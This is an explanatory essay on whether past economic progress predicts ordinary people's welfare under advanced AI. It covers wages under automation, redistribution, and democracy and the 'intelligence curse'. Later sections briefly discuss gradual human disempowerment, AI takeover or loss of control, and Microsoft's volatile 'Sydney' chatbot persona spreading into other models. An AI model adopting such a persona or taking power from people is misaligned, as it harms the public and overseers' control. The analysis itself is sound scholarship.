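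World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper after inflation. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for 576.07 dollars, because the basket had lost nearly 58 per cent of its value. Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?* adds that Simon had originally proposed a stake of 10,000 dollars, which would have cost the losers ten times as much. Simon also took the greater risk, since Ehrlich's group could lose at most 1,000 dollars while his own potential loss had no limit.

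The result of the Simon-Ehrlich bet depended heavily on its dates. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61 per cent of the 98 bets, with an average return of 10.5 per cent. Over 25-year periods he would have won 59 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010) reports a count by Paul Kedrosky in which Simon wins eight of the ten bets that start in the 1980s but four of the ten that start in the 1990s.

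These counts don't show that Ehrlich was right about scarcity. The 98 periods overlap, so a single jump in prices can affect ten of them, and the data end during a commodity boom. An earlier analysis cited by Kiel and colleagues used ten separate decades of the twentieth century and found that Simon would have won five of them by large margins, as well as a bet on the whole century. Simon's defenders also measure prices in working time. An American blue-collar worker in 2018 could buy the same metals with 89 per cent less work than one in 1900. That shows how much better off workers became, but rising wages lower this kind of price even if metal is no easier to find.

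Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet, on fifteen trends that they expected to get worse over ten years, including global temperature, tropical forest, farmland per person and the number of species. Simon refused. He said it was like being asked to bet on the condition of the running track when he had predicted that the athletes would do better. A later analysis found that he would have lost on 11 of the 15. Some of those losses are weak evidence about human welfare. As Bet On It's *Truth Serum* explains, the researchers gave Ehrlich the point on farmland per person because population growth alone was enough to reduce it. But several of the trends, including global warming, were real harms that Ehrlich and Schneider had forecast correctly.

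The record of past doom forecasts is a good reason to distrust those that extend a trend and assume people will do nothing about it. It is weaker evidence against doom forecasts in general, because nobody has drawn a fair sample of them and people tend to remember the spectacular failures. The record also could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, since no one would survive to record it.

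Simon also based his argument on a mechanism rather than on the trend. He expected materials to become cheaper because shortages give people a reason and time to respond. That explanation fits the history of metals fairly well, but it fits advanced AI only if people would still have the time and power to respond.

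## How technology has raised wages, and what changes if machines can do the work

New technology has raised most people's living standards mainly by raising their pay. Most adults own few assets that earn income, so they share in economic growth through their wages. If higher productivity keeps leading to higher pay, advanced AI should make ordinary people richer, as earlier inventions eventually did. But pay has not always risen with productivity, and it would probably stop doing so if machines could do all paid work.

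### From an invention to a pay rise

Any number of people can use an idea at once, so a better way of making steel is as useful to the thousandth steelworks as to the first. But each extra machine adds less output than the last if knowledge and the number of workers stay the same. In standard growth models, output per person therefore grows in the long run only as fast as technology improves, as the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy explains in a report on economic growth. In the richest countries, output per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years.

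When better methods let each worker produce more, employers want more workers and bid up real wages (wages adjusted for changes in prices). Wages rise even in jobs that technology has barely changed. Barbers cut hair about as fast as they did a century ago, but they earn far more because barbershops compete with factories and offices for staff. Governments tax these wages to fund schools, hospitals and pensions.

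Technology that raises average output per worker may not raise wages, because employers base pay on what one more worker would add. Suppose ten weavers each make 10 yards of cloth a day by hand, and an eleventh would add another 10. The owner then buys a machine that makes 300 yards a day and needs two people to run it. Output per worker rises from 10 yards to 150, but a third person at the machine would add nothing. The other eight weavers have to look for work elsewhere, and the added competition for those jobs pushes down their wages.

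In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) call the belief that higher productivity always raises pay the "productivity bandwagon". They point out that real wages have fallen for a significant fraction of American workers since about 1980, a period of rapid automation, but their main example of higher productivity failing to raise pay is much older.

### Britain's long wait for higher wages

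According to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123 per cent compared with 90 per cent.

Allen explains both periods by the supply of capital, meaning machines, buildings and other equipment. The new inventions made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit rose from about 10 per cent to more than 20. Owners saved and invested much of this income. By the middle of the century, the country had enough capital to make full use of the new technology, and wages began to rise in line with output. In this account, wages could rise without workers first winning a political struggle.

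Acemoglu and Johnson give politics a larger role. They follow the cotton industry, where machines cut the time needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton from more than 50,000 hours to about 300 by 1795. This at first helped handloom weavers, who were needed to turn the cheap yarn into cloth. Then factories installed power looms, and the weavers' real earnings fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820. Cotton factory workers' real wages fell by about a tenth over the same years.

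On this view, workers began to share properly in the gains only after about 1850, because railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work and because workers gained votes and the right to bargain through unions. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote. Factory owners also agreed among themselves not to hire workers who had left another local employer.

The timing partly fits both accounts. By Allen's figures, real wages grew by 0.86 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860, when most workers still had no vote, so political power cannot explain why wages started to rise. But between 1860 and 1900, when Parliament gave many working men the vote and strengthened the legal position of unions, wages grew faster than output per worker. Bargaining power may well have contributed.

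The economic historian Nicholas Crafts doubts that the gap was so large. His *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020) corrects the rise in output per worker to 39 per cent and finds that the share of national income paid to workers hardly changed. Wages bought little more than before, partly because the cotton goods that Britain made became cheaper relative to the things workers bought. Population was also growing by more than 1 per cent a year. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820, so even a small rise was an achievement. Another historian, Gregory Clark, puts the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 at 46.5 per cent, which would mean that there was no pause, but Allen and Crafts both reject that estimate.

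How far the average worker fell behind is uncertain, but nobody seriously disputes that weavers' livelihoods collapsed. By many estimates, wages in general took longer than an average working life to reflect the new productivity. Even a weaver who correctly expected the power loom to make Britain richer could be ruined by it.

### Tasks lost and tasks gained

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain why some inventions raise wages and others lower them, using a model in which production is a list of tasks, each done by people or by machines. Automation has a *displacement effect*, because machines take over tasks that people used to do. It also has a *productivity effect*, because cheaper production raises output and so increases demand for the tasks people still do. New technology can also have a *reinstatement effect* by creating tasks that people do better than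 machines, such as repairing engines or designing software.

Total wages equal output multiplied by labour's share of it. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share equals the share of tasks that people do, so if automation reduces people's share of tasks from 60 to 50 per cent, labour's share of output falls from 60 to 50 per cent too.

| Case | Output | Tasks done by people | Total wages |
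|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Machines slightly cheaper than workers | 105 | 50% | 52.5 |
| Machines much cheaper than workers | 130 | 50% | 65 |
| Much cheaper machines, plus new tasks for people | 130 | 60% | 78 |

If the number of workers stays the same, average pay moves in proportion to total wages. Mediocre automation is therefore worse for workers than brilliant automation, because it takes over as many tasks but adds less to output. The best case for workers also depends on new tasks. About half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks had changed. But Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the thirty years before their study, automation displaced workers faster than in earlier decades, while new tasks appeared more slowly.

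The new jobs that replaced old ones helped workers only because machines could not do them. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. Someone who writes instructions for an AI system, for example, has to define a goal, draft a text, read the result, judge it and decide whether to try again. People did all of these things long before AI. If machines can do each of them, they can also do the new job from the day it appears. New kinds of work could then keep appearing without creating any need for human workers.

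### The cost of a machine as a ceiling on pay

Full automation is a state in which machines can do every paid task more cheaply than people. To see what it would do to wages, take a bookkeeper who earns 200 dollars a day. Suppose an AI system can do a day of the same work equally well with 10 hours of computing at 4 dollars an hour. The employer can now get the work done for 40 dollars, so the bookkeeper cannot keep charging more than that. If the price of computing falls to 2 dollars an hour, the most that the bookkeeper can earn falls to 20 dollars a day. In general,

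highest possible wage = computing needed for the work × price of computing

In the past, a displaced bookkeeper could move to work that no machine could do at any price. Under full automation, the cost of using a machine instead limits wages in every occupation. That limit may be higher for plumbers, because robots that can crawl under a sink are expensive. Bookkeepers could retrain as plumbers, but their pay would then depend on the price of those robots.

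The ceiling on wages need not fall to zero. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy where computing power always has other valuable uses, so a person who does a job frees some of it for something else. Wages in the model settle at the value of the computing power that workers save, while output keeps growing with the total amount of computing power. Suppose all human work is worth as much as 100 units of computing power. If the economy has 100 units, workers receive half of all income. With 900 units they receive a tenth, and with 9,900 units a hundredth, though their wages stay the same.

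Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, a condition quoted in Fortune (2026). The argument is that people could always keep producing for one another as they did before, so they would trade with machines only if that made them better off on average. It fails if people and machines also need the same land or energy, because the owners of the machines could outbid everyone else. Even if the argument holds, many individuals could lose.

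### Four paths for wages

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines gradually become able to do harder ones. They simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Each year they take over 1% of the tasks still left to people | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
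| Baseline AGI | They can do every task within 20 years | They rise a little, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | They can do every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | They take over many tasks quickly, but some remain very hard | They collapse, then start to recover after about 9 years |

The scenarios differ partly in whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. If they do, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there are always harder tasks, wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to the growth of capital. Having more machines per worker raises wages by making people scarcer in the tasks that only they can do. Automation can lower wages by letting machines spread into more tasks and crowding people into fewer.

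Wages can therefore collapse well before full automation. With the amount of capital at the start of the simulations, an extra worker would be worth no more than an extra machine once machines could do about 82 per cent of tasks. The wage would then drop to what a person could produce without machines, about 64 per cent below its starting level on the paper's numbers. Korinek and Suh are gloomier than Restrepo partly because their model starts with a great deal of capital that is useless without workers, who then lose that advantage.

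The speed of automation matters even if hard tasks never run out. With the paper's parameter values, faster automation means faster wage growth as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 9 per cent a year. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 per cent, wages collapse and do not recover. The parameters are only illustrative, so these percentages are not forecasts. But they show how two centuries of rising wages under gradual automation could be a poor guide to a much faster version of the same process.

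Output follows a very different path from wages. In the baseline AGI scenario, it eventually grows by 18 per cent a year because machines can build more machines without more workers. For a similar reason, Open Philanthropy's report describes growth above 30 per cent a year as plausible this century, but far from certain, because a few tasks that are hard to automate could limit overall growth.

### Work that people might keep

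Many economists reply with the principle of comparative advantage, which goes back to David Ricardo. Even if machines are better than people at everything, they should do whatever they are relatively best at and leave the rest to people. This is a good reason to expect that people could still find work, but it is little guide to what they would earn. Restrepo adds that the division of labour would not last in any work that the economy needs in growing amounts. As machines multiplied and the number of people did not, machines would eventually have to do some of the people's share as well, and the cost of using them would set the price of that work. The reply holds only if using machines to do whatever a person does best continues to cost more than the person needs to live on. Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but two years later he wrote that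 if machinery could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour.

Customers may also insist on human workers. Korinek and Suh find that enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, could keep wages growing even when full automation is technically possible. Either the law would have to reserve these jobs for people, or customers would have to prefer people even when machines were much cheaper and better. Restrepo doubts that parents would refuse a better machine diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. A preference for people seems most likely to last where customers care who does the work, as with a priest or a football player, and least likely where they mainly want a result. Customers would also need an income, which in a highly automated economy would come mostly from owning machines.

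Scarce inputs could also protect wages if they are inputs that machines need, such as chips and electricity, because the machines that compete with workers would then be expensive. Restrepo cites estimates from 2023 that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By these estimates, the computers matched between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. If their total power doubled every year, they would take 16 to 23 years to match eight billion people. But many jobs need far less computing than a whole brain performs, so pay in those jobs could fall much sooner.

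Workers fare worse when land or minerals are scarce. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that receives a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. The resource limits how much capital the economy can usefully build, so automation eventually outpaces the growth of capital.

### Living from capital instead of wages

Low wages need not mean low living standards if people have another source of income. The optimist's best answer to full automation is that redistribution could provide that income at a low tax rate. Suppose income per person rose tenfold from today's world average of about 20,000 dollars, and nearly all of it went to the owners of capital. A worldwide tax of 10 per cent on that income would be enough to pay everyone 20,000 dollars a year. With 18 per cent annual growth and a stable population, income per person would rise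 tenfold in about 14 years.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that, without redistribution, full automation would make inequality grow without limit. The economist Thomas Piketty wrote in 2013 that wealth tends to become ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. When owners accumulated more hammers, the hammers became less valuable and the workers who used them became more valuable, so wages rose and returns fell. Accumulating hammers would no longer have this effect if robots could use them in place of workers.

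Suppose two families both earn 10 per cent a year on their capital. One saves 60 per cent of its income and the other saves 30 per cent, so their wealth grows by 6 and 3 per cent a year. After fifty years, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's has more than quadrupled. In a fully automated economy, only taxes, gifts and disasters would slow this divergence.

Income and wealth in America are already very unequal. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for incomes would rise to about 0.75, above the highest income figure recorded in any country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. In practice, incomes could become even more unequal because the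 poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, typically their own homes, which would gain little from automation, and 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. For about 75 years they have, on average, grown faster than rich countries by combining imported equipment and know-how with plentiful labour. Much of the fall in extreme poverty since 1990 came from this kind of growth in Asia. If labour no longer adds much to production, each country's income would depend on the capital and natural resources it already has.

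Trammell and Patel conclude that a global and highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that their essay mixes up several issues, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. These issues affect the conclusion. If machines wear out quickly, owners must spend much of their income replacing them. A tax on capital can fall partly on workers if it discourages investment in the machines they use, though this matters less as the economy approaches full automation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that economists in these debates often leave their key assumptions unstated. For example, any forecast of who will own the world's capital in a century assumes that people will still control the machines and that courts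 will still enforce property rights.

Governments would need the new taxes for their own budgets too. A 30 per cent tax on wages brings in 18 per cent of national income if workers receive 60 per cent of that income, but only 3 per cent if they receive 10 per cent. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies bill for use. Governments would collect it where customers use the AI, so countries with no AI companies would also get revenue. The proposal doesn't solve the problem of models that people run on their own computers, and companies would probably pass some of the cost on to customers. Spreading ownership more widely, for instance through public investment funds, would avoid some of these difficulties, but people with no savings would need to receive their shares before wages collapsed. All these remedies depend on governments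 wanting to help people whose work they no longer need.

### Evidence from 2026

AI systems have become much better at paid work in about a year. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. At the time, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3 per cent.

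The share of projects that the best agent failed fell by about 40 per cent in 13 months. That is more than twice the yearly rate that leads wages to collapse in Korinek and Suh's illustration. But the index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver over the internet, and it measures what AI can do, not whether customers have stopped paying people to do it. The result makes full automation of such work seem much closer, but it cannot show whether living standards have risen or fallen.

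Employment figures are closer to that question but harder to interpret. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, reported in Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its pre-pandemic trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

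The 1.5 million figure depends on extending an old trend, which might have ended even without AI. The decline also began more than two years before the best agent scored 2.5 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, so AI is unlikely to explain all of it. The number of jobs also doesn't show what happened to pay. Still, a shortage of new openings would be an early sign of displacement, and it would hurt young people most because they don't already have jobs to keep.

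Studies of AI's earlier effects on work have had mixed results. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, cites research that linked AI to employment growth in Europe before chatbots spread, and other research that found job losses in American local labour markets. A study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found only small effects on earnings and hours in the first years of chatbot use. Workplaces changed slowly in those years, but that was before the large improvement in AI in 2026, so the study doesn't show that they will keep changing slowly.

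MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. Other parts of making a useful program, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, seem to have held output back. That is good for people who do those tasks, as long as AI cannot do them too. But extra code improves living standards only if it leads to programs that people use, and so far much of it apparently has not.

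## Whether people's gains depended on their being needed

Perhaps the best reason to doubt that past progress will continue with advanced AI is that governments might not want to share the gains. On this view, rulers and employers treated ordinary people better over the past two centuries largely because they needed them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. If machines took over these roles, ordinary people could lose both their wages and their political power, which is their best means of regaining what they lost.

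### Why elites shared power

Until the nineteenth century, small elites governed most Western countries. They then gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains this as a way to make a promise of redistribution believable. The poor can seriously threaten a revolution only occasionally, mostly in a crisis. The elite can offer them money, but everyone knows it could stop paying once the danger has passed. The vote is harder to take back, so the poor keep their influence over taxes and spending after the threat is gone.

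Suppose the poor can threaten a revolution in one year out of ten, and a revolution would gain them 4 units a year. If the elite pays them 10 units in each of those years and nothing in between, they average 1 unit a year and would do better to revolt. If they can vote themselves 5 units every year, they have no reason to revolt. The elite then pays more than it would like but keeps most of its property. Earl Grey, the prime minister who widened the British franchise in 1832, reportedly said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

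In simplified form, an elite has reason to accept democracy when

*D* < *R*

where *D* is what it expects to lose to the policies voters choose, and *R* is what it expects to lose by refusing them the vote, through revolts, strikes, unwilling soldiers and the cost of repression. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, makes a similar comparison. He adds that economic growth lowers the effective cost of democracy to the rich, because the richer they are, the less they miss the money they pay in tax.

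### How automation could undo the bargain

In a 2021 essay, Ben Garfinkel points out how rare democracy has been. He uses Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to explain why it spread when it did and why automation might reverse that. Landowners had feared giving people the vote because an elected government could easily divide up their land. As industry grew, the elite had less reason to fear voters, and refusing people the vote became riskier. Full automation would remove most of these incentives to allow democracy.

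| | Industrial economy | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | They halt production and disrupt long supply chains | They halt nothing |
| War | Mass armies need willing recruits | Machines replace most soldiers |
| Revolt | Crowds in cities can threaten the government | Automated forces can suppress them |
| Schools and welfare | Employers benefit from a healthy, skilled workforce | Employers gain nothing from them |
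| Redistribution | Seizing factories disrupts production, and owners can threaten to leave | Redistribution is simple, and people without wages demand more of it |

In the formula, the first three changes reduce *R* and the last two increase *D*. Garfinkel describes the present as a valley between industrialisation and automation in which conditions happen to suit democracy.

The claim that *R* would fall is more convincing than the claim that *D* would rise. Boix expects AI to make wealth easier to move abroad, which would limit how much voters could take. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues find that democracy doesn't reliably reduce inequality, even after taxes, so elites may have less to fear from voters than the theory assumes. And if AI made an economy ten times richer, a modest tax could support everyone. But an elite that would lose nothing by refusing democracy would not choose to accept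 even a small loss. Under full automation, democracy might therefore have to rely on something other than the elite's self-interest, such as laws the elite could not change or values it shared.

### How strong the historical evidence is

In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), a review of research on why democracies arose and lasted, von Knebel found that support for these links is uneven. The link with war is among the better supported. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars, and leaders found it easier to raise large armies when they also extended political rights. Wars also required higher taxes, and citizens asked for the vote in return for paying them.

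The end of conscription is a more encouraging example. Armies stopped needing so many men, and the United States ended its draft in 1973, with most of western Europe following after the Cold War. None of these governments took the vote away from the young men it no longer called up. Rights can therefore outlast one of the needs that helped create them, though these governments still depended on the same people's work and taxes.

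Education is less clearly linked to people's being needed. Von Knebel cites evidence that industrial employers in Britain and the United States came to depend on educated workers, but notes that the benefits of schooling take decades to arrive and that any one factory owner would get little of them. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that many European and Latin American states expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts, chiefly to teach obedience. So governments sometimes educated people out of fear of them rather than a need for their skills.

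Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt, the centre of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, was the main cause of democracy, because countries where many citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libya under Muammar Gaddafi had 15.5 guns per 100 people, but it still took NATO air power to bring him down. Gun ownership is a poor test of the theory, though, because people can threaten a government without using weapons. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, partly because they persuaded more soldiers, police and officials to stop cooperating. This supports Garfinkel's worry, since a ruler with automated forces would not have to fear them changing sides.

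Von Knebel's review also concentrates on transitions that leaders started or helped along, which may overstate the importance of deliberate choice by elites. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined every democratisation since 1800 and found that in more than two-thirds of cases, rulers let democracy in through mistakes they made while trying to prevent it. If so, democracy never depended closely on whether elites gained from it. But a ruler's mistake matters only if someone can take advantage of it, which would also be harder against automated police.

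Another objection is that modern economies may not have created democracy, in which case a new kind of economy might not destroy it. Rich countries are much more likely than poor ones to be democracies, which suggests that economic development brings democracy. But Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, found that the link disappeared when they compared each country with its own past instead of with other countries. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that their method was bound to find no effect, and that a small change to it reveals a strong one. *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* finds effects that differ between countries, depending on colonial history and early institutions.

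Neither side of this dispute directly tests Garfinkel's argument, because the argument is about how much people are needed, not about income. A country that discovers oil can get richer without needing its people any more than before.

The record of rich democracies is more reassuring. Boix reports 69 breakdowns of democracy between 1800 and 2007, none in a country with income per person above $10,000 in 1996 prices. V-Dem has since reclassified Hungary, where income is well above that level, as an autocracy. One exception does not overturn the pattern, but every country in the record still needed most of its people to work. Wealth may have protected democracy partly because it came from educated workers who could make demands.

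### Oil states and the "intelligence curse"

States that live off oil, which political scientists call rentier states, offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing many people. Such a government has little financial reason to provide schools, fair courts or good roads for everyone, because its revenue doesn't depend on what most people produce. The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares these states with a future AI economy. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to have even less reason to invest in people, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to run their wells, offices and armies.

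They suggest watching where governments get their revenue as a warning sign. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average country of the OECD, a club of mostly rich states. Oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, while mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. But Norway and Congo get similar shares of their revenue from resources, even though Norwegians have some of the highest living standards in the world and the Congolese some of the lowest. That share therefore predicts little by itself.

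Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press before it found oil. It put the proceeds into a public fund, which Drago and Laine valued at more than 300,000 dollars per person. They cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly high levels of democracy did not. This is good evidence that strong institutions can control a large new source of wealth, but weaker evidence about full automation, because about 70 per cent of Norway's revenue still comes from other sources, chiefly the work and spending of its people.

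Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a closer comparison. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had had the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threats each ruler faced. Rebels were already fighting the Omani sultan's government, so he had to win over the population, whereas Equatorial Guinea's president could keep the money for a small circle.

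Drago and Laine think that AI would make concessions like Oman's less likely, since a government that could detect and defeat every revolt would not need to buy people off. Eibl and Hertog's explanation supports them. Oman's people did not have to be productive to gain from the oil, but they gained partly because some of them threatened the government.

The Gulf monarchies also show that citizens of oil states are not always poor. Saudi Arabia and Oman both score "very high" on the Human Development Index, and their citizens receive free schooling and health care, and many have government jobs. Irwin and colleagues are wrong to write that most of them live in abject poverty. But these citizens cannot vote out their rulers, and they risk prison for criticising them. If the Gulf is a guide to an automated economy, material living standards could hold up much better than freedom of expression.

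Researchers disagree about whether oil causes dictatorship. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared oil states with their own earlier history and found that growing dependence on oil had not made them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over the oil companies and began to keep most of the profits. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for comparing them to prove much. Economists also dispute whether oil harms the rest of the economy. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, points out that the experience of countries such as Norway, Australia and Chile does not support the idea that it necessarily crowds out manufacturing.

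### People who were needed but had no power

The Gulf also has many people whom the economy badly needs. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine out of ten residents are foreigners, and they do most of the work outside government. Yet they have far fewer rights than citizens, who are much less essential to production. Plantation owners in the Americas needed their slaves even more, but denied them almost all rights. When labour was scarce in eastern Europe from the fifteenth century onwards, many landlords tied peasants to the land instead of paying them more.

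Being needed helps people only if they can refuse to cooperate. Workers who can strike, leave or vote can turn an employer's need for them into higher pay, which slaves mostly cannot do. The gains of the past two centuries depended on laws and movements that gave people the power to refuse, as well as on demand for their work.

Some people have also done well without being needed. Rich democracies spend about 8 per cent of national income on public pensions, mostly for people who will never work or fight again. Pensioners vote in large numbers, many younger people love them, and nearly everyone expects to be old one day. Pensions are probably the best everyday evidence that votes and values can protect people who no longer produce anything. But other voters in these countries still work, and governments have never had to extend this kind of protection to almost everyone at once.

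### When competition no longer favours people

Garfinkel's argument depends on what elites want. In a broader version, competition could make people worse off even if nobody wants that. Companies or countries that rely on slower, more expensive people may lose to those that don't. Farming may have spread this way. If Karnofsky is right, farming made the average life worse, but it fed more people per square kilometre, so farmers could outnumber foragers and take their land.

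The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that competition among our descendants will shape the far future. In a 2009 essay he called the present a "dream time", in which wealth has grown faster than population, so people can keep beliefs and habits that don't help them survive. He expects this to end eventually because selection favours whoever reproduces most. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a faster version of this process, in which computers run copies of human minds. Owners can copy the most productive minds at will, so wages fall to the cost of running one more copy.

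The philosopher Nick Bostrom worried in 2004 that competition might also remove much of what people value. Humour, love and play may have helped our ancestors to reproduce, but a future worker without them might be cheaper. At the extreme, a civilisation could keep growing even if nobody in it was conscious any more, which Bostrom has compared to a Disneyland without children. He thought that only a single worldwide authority, or equally effective coordination, could reliably prevent this.

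These arguments cover very long periods, and they assume that no group can stop the competition or escape it. Families in rich countries have already resisted one kind of selection by having few children although they could afford more. Hanson would reply that the groups who still have many children will eventually outnumber the rest. But that could take centuries, which would leave plenty of time to agree on limits. AI systems could cut that time drastically because people can copy them in minutes.

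*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to the next few decades. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they cannot function without people. Ordinary decisions to replace people with AI could weaken both kinds of influence, even without a sudden takeover by hostile machines.

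Consumers account for about 70 per cent of American spending, and most of them earn their money by working. Companies make coffee because people with wages want it. If AI did the work, companies would make more of what machines needed and their owners wanted. People might still get richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse case, competition for land and energy could price them out of food and housing.

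Ideas have always needed people to spread them. The Shakers, a religious movement that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the nineteenth century and now have almost none. Communities that adopt very harmful ideas also tend to fail, which sets a rough limit on how harmful a lasting culture can be. If AI systems could keep an idea alive without human followers, this limit would no longer apply. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, later models learned from them, and it became easy to bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

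Automation would reduce the state's need for taxpayers, and for soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Laws could become too complicated for anyone to understand without AI. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft, carry out and explain the laws.

People might use one of these systems to correct another, for instance by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people depend even more on the state when it no longer needed them. A government that provides its citizens' whole income can threaten to stop paying. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't show that redistribution would fail. Pensioners already depend on the state without being subservient to it, and the danger would be smaller if people owned shares that officials could not withhold.

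*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the argument also depends on AI continuing to advance without interruption. If important tasks stay hard to automate, the people who do them will keep some bargaining power.

### Who would own and control the AI

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers the most detailed reply. If people stop earning wages, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people too. Competition does not change this, because an owner can let an AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits. Even if AI systems could earn money for themselves, governments could tax that income heavily. People with money would also decide which films, friendships and ideas succeeded, whether people or AI systems produced them.

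The same reply also objects that the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies are unlikely to all lose control without noticing. Honest AI systems that did what their users wanted would warn these leaders, who are few enough to make a deal. On this view, a future in which every human loses power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as one in which a few people take nearly all the power, or one in which badly designed AI causes a catastrophe.

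This is a good answer to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. But it should not reassure most people much, since on this view wages would still disappear and power would probably become very concentrated. Having human shareholders would not make someone who owns no shares much safer. The progress argument is about whether ordinary lives will improve, and for ordinary people, most of what Garfinkel, Drago and Laine fear would still happen even if this answer is right.

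Some historical evidence suggests that legal ownership can protect people who have lost their economic role. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that English landowners lost power to industrialists despite starting with most of the wealth. Many of their descendants still remained rich because the law protected their property. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson makes the related point that today's workers could vote to seize everything retired people own but rarely consider it, partly because the same laws protect workers too. Ordinary people with some property could hope for similar treatment if whoever controlled the machines still relied on those laws.

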